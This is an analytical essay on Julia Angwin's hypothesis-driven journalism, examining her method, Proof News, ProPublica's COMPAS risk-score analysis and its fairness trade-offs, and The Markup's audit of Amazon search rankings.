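# Julia Angwin's argument for hypothesis-driven journalism as AI accountability

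## What Angwin argues and the method she proposes

Julia Angwin is an American investigative journalist who has covered technology companies for more than two decades. She studied mathematics at the University of Chicago. At the *Wall Street Journal* she worked with engineers to find out how companies track people online, and at ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, she reported on a criminal risk score and on Facebook's advertising. In 2018 she founded The Markup, a newsroom that put engineers and reporters on the same projects. She left in 2023 and launched Proof News, a much smaller nonprofit, in early 2024. According to Proof News' *Team* page, her awards include a Pulitzer Prize, and she currently directs a project on independent media at Harvard.

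Angwin argues that journalists should test algorithms and AI systems to find out what they do, and stop relying on what companies say about them. Her approach, hypothesis-driven journalism, starts from a specific, testable statement and gathers evidence to check it. When the subject is software, this usually means an algorithm audit, a systematic test of what an automated system does. Her newsrooms ran these audits from outside, without the companies' cooperation.

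### The argument in outline

Angwin makes her case in letters to readers and in interviews, so the order here is a reconstruction, but the premises are all hers:

1. Power now often works through complex systems that affect enormous numbers of people and that outsiders cannot see into.
2. The institutions rich enough to build large datasets rarely have a reason to collect facts that would count against them.
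3. Companies' private safety tests and voluntary promises do not tell the public how their products perform, and the United States has chosen not to regulate them.
4. Anecdotes and quotations cannot show whether a failure is typical or a fluke, and many readers no longer take a journalist's word for it.
5. A specific claim, tested on evidence that anyone can inspect, can show how common a failure is.

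Angwin concludes that journalists should run such tests themselves and publish the results with the data, so that public pressure pushes companies to improve.

Much of Angwin's argument rests on her point about anecdotes. In an interview for the Reuters Institute's *Julia Angwin fears the public sphere is about to get worse* (2024), she gave the example of American coverage of immigrants, in which several outlets take a true report of a crime by an immigrant and present it as part of a crime wave that does not exist. Checking the report would not expose the error, because the report is accurate, so someone would have to count the crimes. She calls the habit of collecting a few remarks and treating them as a story "quote hunting", according to Breaking Math's *Can Math Save Journalism?* (2026), a write-up of a podcast interview. She thinks it is fine for covering a supermarket opening but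 useless for showing that an algorithm treats people unfairly.

It follows fairly directly that outside tests can give the public knowledge it lacks. Angwin offers much less evidence that publishing the results makes the products better, which depends on how companies respond to embarrassment.

### The method, step by step

Angwin describes her method most fully in her February 2023 farewell letter to readers of The Markup, which sets out ten lessons. She restated most of them for Proof News in *A Letter From Our Founder* (2024).

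The work starts with choosing a problem. Reporters at The Markup filled in a checklist before they began a project. The top item was how many people the problem affected, and novelty ranked lower. Anybody who uses Google can see that Google's own products take up much of the results page, but the newsroom still spent nearly a year measuring how much, because the quality of those results affects almost everyone.

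Angwin insists that the next step, forming a hypothesis, come before choosing a dataset. In her experience, reporters who open a dataset looking for a story tend to find something merely curious that holds nobody to account. She does not spell out a further, statistical reason, which is that anyone who looks at enough patterns will find some that arose by chance. She wants reporters to start with a tip or a hunch, do some ordinary reporting on it, and sharpen it into a statement that evidence could settle. "Facebook is irredeemably bad" doesn't qualify, and she calls it a hot take. Her example of a testable statement is that Facebook broke its promise to stop recommending political groups during the US presidential election. It specifies a promise and a period, so a reporter could count the recommendations, and a count of zero would have shown the hypothesis was wrong.

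Angwin expects journalists to collect much of their own data, because the people who could assemble it most easily have little wish to, so she hired engineers and people with social science training. How much data journalists need depends on the claim. A single secret court order, which Edward Snowden leaked, was enough to prove that US intelligence agencies were collecting Americans' call records. A claim about how frequently something happens needs a sample, though often a smaller one than people expect. The Markup tested Facebook's recommendations with a panel of just over 1,000 of the site's more than two billion users, and Angwin calls the panel representative.

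The arithmetic partly supports her. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error on a proportion near one half is about 1/√*n*, or roughly three percentage points for 1,000 people, and the size of the whole population hardly affects it. But the formula assumes a random sample. People who agreed to hand over their Facebook data may differ from people who would refuse, and a bigger panel would not fix that, so how the newsroom recruited its panel matters more than the panel's size.

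Raw proportions can also fail to rule out an innocent explanation. For example, Amazon's own products might come first in a search because they are better. Angwin advises using statistics to compare the explanations, even when the result is awkward to explain to readers. She also thinks an article needs more than numbers, so someone still has to knock on doors and find people whose experience shows why the finding matters.

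Before publishing, Angwin then sends her methodology to statisticians and to specialists in the field she is writing about, and gives the subject of the investigation her data, code and analysis so that it can look for errors. She calls the second step adversarial review, and reasons that nobody has a stronger motive than the subject to find a mistake. She never shares the article itself, which she says would be a firing offence in most newsrooms. An ordinary request for comment gives a company a summary of the allegations and a deadline, and the company can do little except deny them.

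When the newsroom publishes an article, it also releases its data and code with a long account of the method. Angwin reports that these accounts often draw more visitors over time than the articles do. Sometimes the newsroom can also release a working tool, such as The Markup's Blacklight, which scans any website for privacy problems. ProPublica later used Blacklight to show that online pharmacies selling abortion pills were passing sensitive data to Google and others.

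The last step is to state the limitations. When The Markup's Emmanuel Martinez investigated racial bias in mortgage approvals, he disclosed in his methodology that he could not get applicants' credit scores because the government does not release them. Angwin adds that the analysis was still robust enough for three federal agencies to cite it. Those citations are weaker support than she suggests, because credit scores are among the first things a lender looks at, and a citation cannot show what the results would have been with the scores included. Martinez's disclosure did let readers see exactly where to challenge the analysis.

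At Proof News, Angwin gathered these elements into an ingredients label, a box that summarises an investigation's hypothesis, sample size, techniques, key findings and limitations. In July 2024 she wrote, in Proof News' *Why News Needs an Ingredients Label*, that all of the newsroom's investigations included one. A box like this can be very useful to somebody who wants to check the work, but it may not be the best way to persuade casual readers to trust it. The *Testimonials* page of Trusting News, an organisation that trains journalists in earning readers' trust, reports research with the University of Georgia on boxes in which journalists explain their process. The explanations worked better inside the story than as separate elements.

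### Limitations in place of objectivity

Angwin presents her method as a replacement for objectivity, the traditional ideal of American newspapers. She complains that "objectivity" and "fairness" are vague, and that reporters who strive for them end up treating unequal claims as equal. If critics say a system discriminates and the company denies it, a balanced article quotes both without helping the reader judge who is right, whereas a test might settle the question.

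Angwin's method has a precedent in journalism. Following the journalist Wesley Lowery, she objects to objectivity as a performance. Because every reporter has biases, she wants an impartial method, with rigorous processes to counter them. Her model is Walter Lippmann, the American journalist and critic, who told apprentice journalists to admire "the patient and fearless men of science" rather than the people who got scoops. Lippmann wanted reporters to give a statement no more credit than it deserved, and to have a feel for probabilities and for how much a particular fact matters. Angwin dates the passage to 1922, the year of his *Public Opinion*, but it seems to come from *Liberty and the News*, a shorter book published in 1920.

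Even with a good method, someone still has to decide that Facebook's promises are worth a year's work and another company's are not, and no ingredients label records that decision. In recent years Angwin has responded by being open about her values. The Breaking Math interview coincided with *On Courage*, a book about resisting authoritarianism that she wrote with Ami Fields-Meyer. The interview's host says she has stopped hiding behind neutrality and has stated her axioms, which are pro-democracy and anti-authoritarian. That openness is honest, but it also gives a sceptical reader more reason to ask whether the tests could have come out the other way.

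### Self-regulation and public pressure

Self-regulation means companies setting, testing and enforcing their own rules, for example through voluntary pledges and private safety tests. Angwin's most detailed criticism of it is in Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* (2024), a methodology paper she wrote with Rina Palta, Proof's data editor, and the scholar Alondra Nelson for their study of chatbots and elections. AI companies look for dangers largely by red teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into producing something harmful. Angwin and her coauthors object that companies usually do this in private and do not share the results. They also object that these tests are a poor guide to how a model performs in ordinary use, since a model that resists every attack may still send a voter to the wrong polling place.

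One large public exercise had taken place at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023, where participants had 50 minutes each to try to make models produce harms from a fixed list. They ran more than 2,000 sessions. Angwin and her co-authors were still waiting for the results when they published six months later. The leading companies had voluntarily committed to test more and disclose more, but Angwin and her co-authors objected that it was unclear what form the testing would take or whether the public would hear about it. They also objected that many of the commitments covered only future models, not those already in use.

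Angwin told the Reuters Institute that because the US had chosen not to regulate AI companies, "the only tool we have is public pressure." She wanted the companies to compete on accuracy, but did not expect them to start until someone published the differences between them. OpenAI's model had done much better than the others in her study, and she said she would "like to believe" that the other companies would feel an incentive to catch up.

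She presents this as a hope. Customers would have to notice the comparison and care enough to switch, and the company would have to fix the underlying weakness, not just improve its performance on the published test questions. The successes she lists in her letter in The Markup also suggest a different route, through government. They include a European law against platforms favouring their own products and an American plan to combat mortgage discrimination. She does not show that her newsroom's work caused either one, but public officials acted in both cases. If her tests usually have their effect this way, publicity works best alongside regulation and is a poor substitute for it.

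Her remark about regulation dates from March 2024 and now needs some qualification. By spring 2026, Illinois had banned therapy bots, as Proof's reporters noted, and other states had passed narrow laws on AI in elections. There was still no federal law on AI in the workplace, the subject Proof had turned to by then.

### Flying cars

Angwin's second complaint, made in the Reuters Institute interview, was that the debate about AI was too focused on whether it would kill us. She compared this to debating how to regulate flying cars before regulating the cars already on the road. The paper on the election study likewise says that work on the future threats of "frontier" models, the most capable ones, displaces plans for the risks people face today.

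Angwin overstated the neglect when she said she had seen nobody testing AI on what it was doing at the time. Her own paper describes several people doing that. AlgorithmWatch, a European research group, had documented wrong answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat about state elections in Germany and Switzerland, and doctors had graded ChatGPT's replies to 284 medical questions. But she was partly right, because there was no public comparison of the leading models on American elections.

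An obvious reply to the flying cars comparison is that testing present products does not settle questions about future ones. A chatbot's errors about polling places in 2024 are very little evidence that a far more capable successor would be safe or unsafe. Angwin and her co-authors partly accept this, writing that they do not intend their results to predict how the models will perform in future, and the companies have since replaced every model they tested. There is also a reason to discuss some dangers early, because if a harm is severe enough, waiting until the product is in use is waiting too long. These points do not count against testing what is on the market, but they do mean that her tests cannot show the debate about future dangers to be a distraction. For that she would need an argument about how likely those dangers are, and she does not give one.

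### How far the comparison with science goes

Despite the name Proof, Angwin doesn't claim that her journalism fully follows the scientific method. In Nieman Lab's *Proof News is Julia Angwin's attempt to bring the scientific method* (2024), she described the method as "something I'm aiming toward but not aiming to achieve" and called it a philosophical approach. Her reason was that journalism has to move faster than science usually can.

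Angwin leaves out ethics review and formal peer review, which matter more than her other omissions. University researchers who study people generally need approval from an ethics board, which checks that participants understand the risks. Proof's journalists have no such board, so the protection of, say, a thousand people who share their Facebook data depends on the newsroom's own care. Angwin does ask experts to examine her work, but she chooses them and decides what to do about their criticisms. At a scientific journal, an editor who did not write the paper chooses the reviewers and can reject it.

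The third omission is advance registration. In some sciences, researchers now deposit a dated hypothesis and analysis plan in a public archive before they collect data. Readers can then see whether the hypothesis changed after the results came in. Angwin's rule that the hypothesis comes before the data has the same purpose, but outsiders cannot confirm that a newsroom followed it. The ingredients label does not let them check, because the hypothesis is published on the same day as the findings.

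This matters because her hypotheses tend to be accusations. She told Nieman Lab that Proof differs from a think tank in its willingness to be adversarial, which requires lawyers and liability insurance. A reporter who has spent months on a suspicion, in a newsroom that exists to hold power to account, has a strong incentive to find that the suspicion was right. An accusation can still be a good hypothesis, as the one about Facebook's broken promise was, but not if almost any result would confirm it.

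The label on Proof's first investigation, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), comes close to that. The hypothesis was that AI models "cannot consistently produce accurate, useful, and fair information" about elections, and that this presents risks to democracy. The label sets no threshold for how many errors would make a model inconsistent, so a model that was right nine times in ten could arguably still have confirmed the hypothesis. The part about democracy is a judgement that no rating of chatbot answers could test. The error rates Proof reported are still informative as measurements, but the hypothesis adds little to them.

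Open data and code are her best safeguard against the risk because they do not depend on the reporter's good faith. Outsiders can rerun the analysis and choose a different measure, as statisticians did after ProPublica released its data on the criminal risk score. Adversarial review can catch errors earlier, but the company has to take part, and the newsroom still has the last word. Expert review is good at finding bad statistics but less good at finding a slanted question. No safeguard in either of her letters covers unpublished tests, and Angwin does not promise to publish when a hypothesis fails. A newsroom that publishes only its confirmed hypotheses will give a misleading picture of the industry even if every article is correct.

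### Proof News since its relaunch

After a pause, Proof News resumed in April 2026 with a new subject, how AI is changing work. Angwin's letter *Proof News is Back* (2026) repeats her earlier complaint that people have written a great deal about whether AI will kill us all or take our jobs, but know less about what it is doing now. The method has changed, however. She writes that Proof was known for data journalism, but that this coverage needs "a more human style of data collection", by which she means reporters talking to nurses, teachers and call centre workers in person.

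Proof News still promises on its *About* page, which it has revised since the relaunch, that reporters will develop a hypothesis, test it and present their findings and limitations in an ingredients label. The 2024 election story includes its label in the body of the text, but the text of three of the main 2026 investigations contains no label or stated hypothesis.

One of them, *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court*, describes how an employer's lawyers obtained the transcripts of a nurse's online therapy after she brought a discrimination claim. *More Stress, Fewer Breaks* is about an app that tells hotel housekeepers which room to clean next, and *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* is about a delivery robot that nurses in Washington state found to be more trouble than help.

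The stories meet Angwin's own standards to different degrees. The therapy story needs only one case to show that such transcripts can end up in court, much as one leaked order was enough for Snowden, but one case cannot show how often this happens. The housekeeping story quotes three housekeepers who use the app, two of whom dislike it and one of whom finds it handy. In 2023 Angwin was glad that the days of interviewing three people in a diner and declaring a trend were over. But the reporter includes the contented housekeeper, says plainly how many she spoke to, and has other evidence, notably a three-year dispute that ended with the big Las Vegas employers agreeing to change how the app works. For the robot story, Proof contacted 14 hospitals that had used the machine. Five confirmed that they still did and the other nine did not reply, which is the kind of fact that belongs in a limitations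 box.

The change has a practical reason. Anyone with an account can put the same question to five chatbots, but an outsider cannot query a housekeeping app that runs inside a hotel on the employer's terms. The people who work under such software may be a reporter's only source on it. In *AI Isn't Just Taking Jobs. It's Transforming Them* (2026), Angwin describes the reporter walking through a resort to find housekeepers willing to talk, when many were afraid to.

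Three articles are too few to show what the newsroom usually does. Proof News listed more than a dozen other pieces between June and mid-October 2026, and at least one of them still relied on counting. In September, its reporters used company data to show that a Talkspace contract in Seattle, meant to widen young people's access to therapy, had served few of them while the company took in millions.

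## The 2016 test of a criminal risk score

The first full example of Angwin's approach was ProPublica's test of COMPAS, a commercial score from Northpointe (now equivant) that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021), Angwin recalls that she first read about such scores in 2014. She knew little about criminal justice, but she knew that Google's advertising system classified her as a man. She doubted that software was ready to predict crime, so she decided to test it.

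Few outsiders had tested such scores. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methodology for the investigation, cites a 2013 review of 19 risk tools by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh, which found that most of the tools had each been checked in only one or two American studies, often run by the people who built the tool. Eric Holder, when he was US attorney general, had asked the federal sentencing commission to look for bias in the scores, but the commission was not doing so.

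### From a records request to a dataset

Angwin and her colleagues Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner wanted to know how accurate COMPAS was and whether it was "biased against certain groups". They chose Broward County, Florida, because it is a large jurisdiction that used the score in deciding whom to release before trial, and Florida has strong open-records laws. They filed a public records request with the sheriff's office and obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the scores of the 11,757 people assessed before trial.

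To check whether the predictions came true, the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records up to 1 April 2016 from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. Misspelt names and wrong dates caused some false matches. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found an error rate of 3.75%, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points.

They took their definition of reoffending from Northpointe's own guide, according to which the score predicts a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. In practice they counted new arrests within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. Using the company's definition was sensible because it gave Northpointe less room to complain that the test was unfair.

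COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are labeled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters combined medium and high into one "higher risk" group, again following the guide, according to which supervision agencies take more interest in both. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people. They put the data and calculations online for anyone to download.

### Two measures from one table

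ProPublica's published counts for Black and white defendants are below.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, labelled low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, labelled low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, labelled higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

COMPAS wrongly labelled 805 Black defendants higher risk, and whether that looks fair depends on the total used for comparison. It gave 2,174 Black defendants the higher-risk label, so 37% of those labels were wrong and 63% were right. The 63% is the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled higher risk who did reoffend. For white defendants, it was 59% (505 out of 854). By this measure, the label was about equally reliable for both groups, and slightly more so for Black defendants.

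Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 805 higher risk, a false positive rate of 45%. For white defendants, the rate was 23% (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS had labelled low risk, was 28% for Black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 48% for white defendants (461 of 966).

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) based its conclusion on the error rates, and its headline called the software "biased against blacks". It also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher-risk score after statistical adjustment for age, sex, previous crimes, the type of charge and later reoffending. This figure matches the false positive rate only by coincidence. For a man aged 25 to 45 with no previous crimes, a felony charge and no later arrest, the published coefficients imply a chance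 of a higher-risk label of about 18% if he was white and 26% if he was Black.

Northpointe published a 37-page critique arguing that the score was unbiased because the label was equally predictive for both races. The company dismissed ProPublica's error counts as being of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". This objection has some merit, because a judge sees the label but cannot know who will reoffend, so she needs to know how likely a person with that label is to do so. If the same label meant a 63% chance of reoffending for one race and 40% for the other, she would have a reason to treat two people with that label differently.

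ProPublica replied in July 2016 that defendants who will not reoffend care about their chance of being wrongly labeled higher risk, and that this chance was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. It quoted Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, who said that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

### Why the score could not pass both tests

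Several groups of researchers then downloaded ProPublica's data to see whether a better score could satisfy both sides. They found that it could not, so long as the two groups reoffend at different rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the simplest version, an identity that connects all the measures:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The identity follows from counting people in a group of N defendants. Of these, pN reoffend, and the score correctly labels (1 − FNR)pN of them higher-risk. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong higher-risk labels for every correct one, so multiplying (1 − FNR)pN by this ratio gives the number of false positives. Dividing that number by the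 (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

In ProPublica's data, p, the share of defendants who reoffended, was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Multiplying the three factors gives a false positive rate of 0.45 for Black defendants (1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720) and 0.23 for white defendants (0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523).

If a score had the same PPV and the same FNR for both groups, the second and third factors would be equal, but the first would still be 1.059 for Black defendants and 0.649 for white defendants. The false positive rate would therefore be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio for COMPAS was 1.9. A score could have equal PPVs and equal false positive rates, but only by missing more Black reoffenders. Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would have had to miss around 70% of them, up from 28%.

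In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions: a given score means the same chance of reoffending in each group, people who do not reoffend have the same average score in each group, and so do people who reoffend. All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at equal rates or the prediction is perfect. Even approximate versions of the conditions can all hold only if the data are close to one of those two cases.

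In December 2016, ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* treated these results as a far-reaching critique of the scores. The results are at least as useful to Northpointe. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the trade-off applies to any way of assigning risk, including human judgement, so some inequality in the error rates would exist even if the score were well designed. The theorem does not show that the inequality is acceptable, or that it had to be as large as it was.

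Chouldechova told ProPublica that she had changed how the scores were interpreted so that they were wrong equally often about both races. The label would then have been right 69% of the time for Black defendants and 59% of the time for white defendants, so it would no longer have meant the same thing for both. She said, "You would have to treat people differently." Broward County's officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used COMPAS. By then, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had cited the controversy in a ruling that upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing.

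ProPublica's reporters calculated the two measures correctly but mixed them up when they explained them, and three times reported a racial difference in the wrong direction. In the July reply they wrote that 45% of Black defendants with higher-risk scores "were misclassified", against 23% of white defendants. The correct figures, in the table, are 37% and 41%. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* they wrote that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but the rates were 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. In December they wrote that white defendants labelled low risk were far more likely to face new charges than comparable Black defendants, but 29% of the white group reoffended, compared with 35% of the Black group. Ordinary readers, who were unlikely to open the spreadsheet, were misinformed about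 what the score did.

### Objections to the analysis

The most hostile academic reply came from Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, published in a federal probation journal in September 2016. They reanalyzed the data ProPublica had shared, using standards from educational testing, under which a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups. They found no such bias. Among defendants labelled low risk, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants reoffended; for medium risk the figures were 53% and 56%, and for high risk 73% and 75%. This is good evidence that the score was fair in Northpointe's sense, but it does not contradict ProPublica's error rates.

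Northpointe objected to merging medium and high risk, as did Flores and colleagues. The company argued that this inflated the false positive rate, which is true, but the merging did not create the racial gap. When ProPublica counted only high scores as positive, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a ratio of about three to one. Flores and colleagues recalculated the rates and got 14% and 5%. They had a better point about what the categories mean. Only about 55% of medium-risk defendants reoffended, so a medium score was not a confident prediction of reoffending, and it is a little harsh to count the other 45% as the software's mistakes.

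They also objected that ProPublica had tested COMPAS on the wrong people. Northpointe had developed its reoffending scales for people under supervision after their cases were decided, such as those on probation, but ProPublica tested only defendants awaiting trial. ProPublica replied that Broward County mainly used the score before trial. That is a good reason if the aim is to learn how the software affected people in Broward. It is a weaker basis for judging COMPAS everywhere, and ProPublica's headline did not limit its claim to the county.

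The critics were clearly right that one of ProPublica's findings was not statistically significant. ProPublica had modeled how soon people reoffended, to see whether a high score meant the same increase in risk for both races. High-risk white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-risk ones, and high-risk Black defendants were 2.99 times as likely. The p-values for the differences between the races were 0.0574 for high scores and 0.0578 for medium ones, both just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The reporters disclosed this and called the first result "almost statistically significant", but still concluded that the score performed differently by race. Flores and colleagues singled out the 0.0578 and argued that with more than 10,000 defendants the threshold should have been 0.001. They used a different model and found no such difference. ProPublica defended the finding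 in its technical response without mentioning the p-value. The main result, the difference in error rates, does not depend on this model.

The adjusted figure of 45% is harder to judge. Northpointe, like Flores and colleagues, thought it was backwards to explain a score using reoffending that happened after it. ProPublica replied that it was testing whether race was still associated with the score among otherwise similar people, not trying to predict anything. That seems a reasonable use of the model, but the COMPAS questionnaire has more than 130 questions and ProPublica's model had only a handful of variables, so answers missing from the model might account for some of the gap.

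ProPublica also answered the base-rate objection with likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher-risk label raises the odds that a person will reoffend. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica presented this as evidence that did not depend on the groups' reoffending rates, but here it does. If a label leaves both groups with similar odds of reoffending, it must have raised the odds more for the group that started lower. The likelihood ratios are therefore another form of the original disagreement and do not settle it.

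Finally, Flores and colleagues complained that ProPublica had not stated its limitations. The methodology gives the rate of false matches but has no section on limitations, though Angwin later made stating them central to her method. The most serious limitation it omits is that an arrest is only a stand-in for a crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the people in the "did not reoffend" rows probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders of one race more often than the other, both ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's could be misleading.

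### The error everyone missed

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Barenstein (2019) identified a mistake in the data that none of these critics had noticed. Barenstein plotted the defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment. ProPublica's criminal records stopped on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica had correctly dropped the later defendants who had not reoffended, but kept 998 who had. Removing them lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

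The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and Barenstein removed none of those. The false negative rates barely change, because COMPAS had labelled the 998 about the same way as the other reoffenders. The positive predictive values fall from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. So the correction does not change ProPublica's main finding, but it makes COMPAS look less useful than either side had believed, since nearly half of the people it labelled higher risk did not reoffend within two years.

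Northpointe had a strong motive to look for mistakes and used the same files but missed this one, which somewhat weakens Angwin's argument for adversarial review. Because the data were public, an outsider with no stake in the dispute found it three years later.

The error persisted after the correction was published. ProPublica's files had become a standard test set for fairness research, and many people use them as they are. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) still applies ProPublica's filters, and 47.1% of the defendants it tests on count as reoffenders, about the same as the rate Flores and colleagues found in the uncorrected file a decade earlier. Angwin's 2021 letter still gives the score's accuracy as 60%.

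### Which meaning of "biased"

Recent work has not settled the dispute in favor of either ProPublica or Northpointe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that "both were right", because they were measuring different things. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) reproduces the disparity ProPublica found, then combines several measures into one overall value for COMPAS, which rises or falls depending on how the measures are weighted.

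*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) is more favourable to ProPublica. Using causal methods, it finds racial bias in the Broward data themselves and concludes that regression models such as COMPAS amplify it. It also argues that correcting for the bias need not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters. If that is right, the problem is more than a choice between two error measures. But causal estimates depend on assumptions about how race, policing and crime are connected, which can be only partly tested with the Broward data. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) warns that the data cover a single county and omit defendants' income and community support.

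More data of the same kind would not have settled the original dispute, because the two sides agreed on most of the numbers. Corbett-Davies and his colleagues at Stanford (2016) called the dispute "a subtle ethical question", and Chouldechova likewise writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

By Angwin's own later standard, the hypothesis "COMPAS is biased" was too vague. It is closer to a testable statement than "Facebook is irredeemably bad", but it leaves open which inequality counts as bias, and people went on to argue about that. A narrower hypothesis would have been that, among defendants who do not reoffend, COMPAS labels Black defendants higher risk more often than white defendants. The data could have refuted this, but they supported it at both cutoffs, in Flores and colleagues' tables as well as ProPublica's, and again after Barenstein's correction.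 The headline added the judgement that this inequality matters most. Someone who thinks a risk score should above all mean the same thing for everyone can accept all of ProPublica's error rates and still reject the headline.

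## The Markup's tests of Amazon and Facebook

Angwin left ProPublica in 2018 because she wanted to run more tests like the one of COMPAS than a general newsroom could support. In a podcast interview, Reimagining the Internet's *Julia Angwin on The Markup's Groundbreaking Data Journalism*, she recalled that a big newsroom might have ten data reporters for hundreds of colleagues, and that she was always in a little trouble for using more than her share. She also disliked that reporters usually formed a view from anecdotes before they asked for data. In *Watch out, algorithms* (Schmidt, 2018), she said that a reporter orders data from the data desk "like it's a hamburger", and that there is a fight if the data contradict the reporter's view. At The Markup, programmers would help choose the question. The founders raised $23 million, including $20 million from the philanthropy of Craigslist founder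 Craig Newmark, and programmers came to make up about half the newsroom.

In April 2019, before The Markup had published anything, executive director Sue Gardner dismissed her co-founder Angwin as editor-in-chief. Angwin said that Gardner wanted to replace evidence-driven reporting with advocacy against technology companies. Gardner denied this and said the mission had not changed. Most of the editorial staff resigned in protest, and in August Angwin returned as editor-in-chief while Gardner left. In their 2018 mission statement, the founders had promised both to test hypotheses with data and to "raise the cost of bad behavior and spur reforms", so the statement doesn't settle who was right.

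The Markup launched in February 2020, and audits of algorithms made up most of its first year's work. Angwin describes the techniques in The Markup's *Our First Year* (2021). For one story, reporters signed up a new Gmail account for hundreds of political newsletters to see which ones Google sent to the promotions folder. For another, they obtained the prices that the insurer Allstate proposed to charge every customer in Maryland. Angwin thought it "kind of insane" that journalists had to do this. A reporter covering airlines would request safety records from the regulator rather than inspect the planes, but no regulator oversaw the big technology companies.

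### Amazon's top slot

The Amazon study began with a statement the company had made to Congress. Antitrust investigators had asked if Amazon's algorithm considered whether a product was one of its private labels. The Markup quotes the company's written answer that it did not, but sellers said it did.

The reporters Leon Yin and Adrianne Jeffries tested this from outside Amazon. According to The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its "Brands" in Search Results* (2021), the newsroom collected 11,342 popular search terms and ran them on one day in January 2021, using software that imitated a shopper who had not logged in. It kept the 3,492 searches whose first page included at least one Amazon brand, counting both the company's own labels and products that other firms sell only on Amazon. No public list of these products existed, so the team built one with 137,428 entries.

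Amazon brands made up 5.8% of the products in these searches but appeared in the first slot 19.5% of the time, almost as often as competing brands (20.8%), which made up 76.9% of the products. Advertisers had bought the first slot in the other searches, so Amazon brands filled almost half of the top slots that Amazon had not sold.

These shares alone don't prove favouritism, so The Markup compared the Amazon products with their rivals on ratings and reviews. In about two-thirds of the cases where an Amazon brand came first, it had a lower star rating than competitors further down the page. But those competitors had both better ratings and more reviews in only 28% of the top placements. In the rest, the comparison was mixed or favoured Amazon.

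Yin then took the first and second unsponsored products on each page, which gave him 1,415 pairs. He used a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to predict which product in each pair Amazon had put first. Each of the 500 trees based its vote on up to three questions about the pair, such as which product had more reviews or whether one was an Amazon brand. With all seven pieces of information, the forest was right 73.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

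Yin removed one piece of information at a time and retrained the forest to find out which pieces mattered. Accuracy fell to 63.5% without the brand, 69.9% without the number of reviews, and 71.9% without star ratings. One of the seven pieces was a random number, included as a control, and removing it lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The 1.3-point drop without star ratings is therefore hard to distinguish from noise, unlike the 9.7-point drop without the brand. Knowing only the brand was enough to pick the first product 70.7% of the time.

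Angwin later said this result showed that brand was "the most important factor" in predicting the winner. That is true only of the factors Yin tested. He left out price, because package sizes varied too much to compare, and he could not see sales, clicks or returns. Amazon tells sellers that better-selling products tend to appear earlier. If Amazon's own brands sold more because they were cheaper, an algorithm that ranked by sales and ignored brands could produce the same pattern. The number of reviews is a crude substitute for sales, a limitation acknowledged in the methodology.

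Amazon did not dispute the data or the analysis, and declined to answer dozens of questions. Its spokesperson, Nell Rona, wrote that the company does not favour its brands in search, and that listings labelled "featured from our brands" were "merchandising placements" and not search results. The distinction matters because 83.9% of the Amazon brands in the top slot carried that label. Without those listings, the published percentages imply that Amazon brands held the top slot in about 3% of searches, or roughly 13% of the top slots that went to neither an advertiser nor a labelled placement. Amazon brands were about 7% of unsponsored products, so they were still overrepresented at the top of ordinary results, but much less than the headline figures suggest. The random forest may largely have detected the labelled placements.

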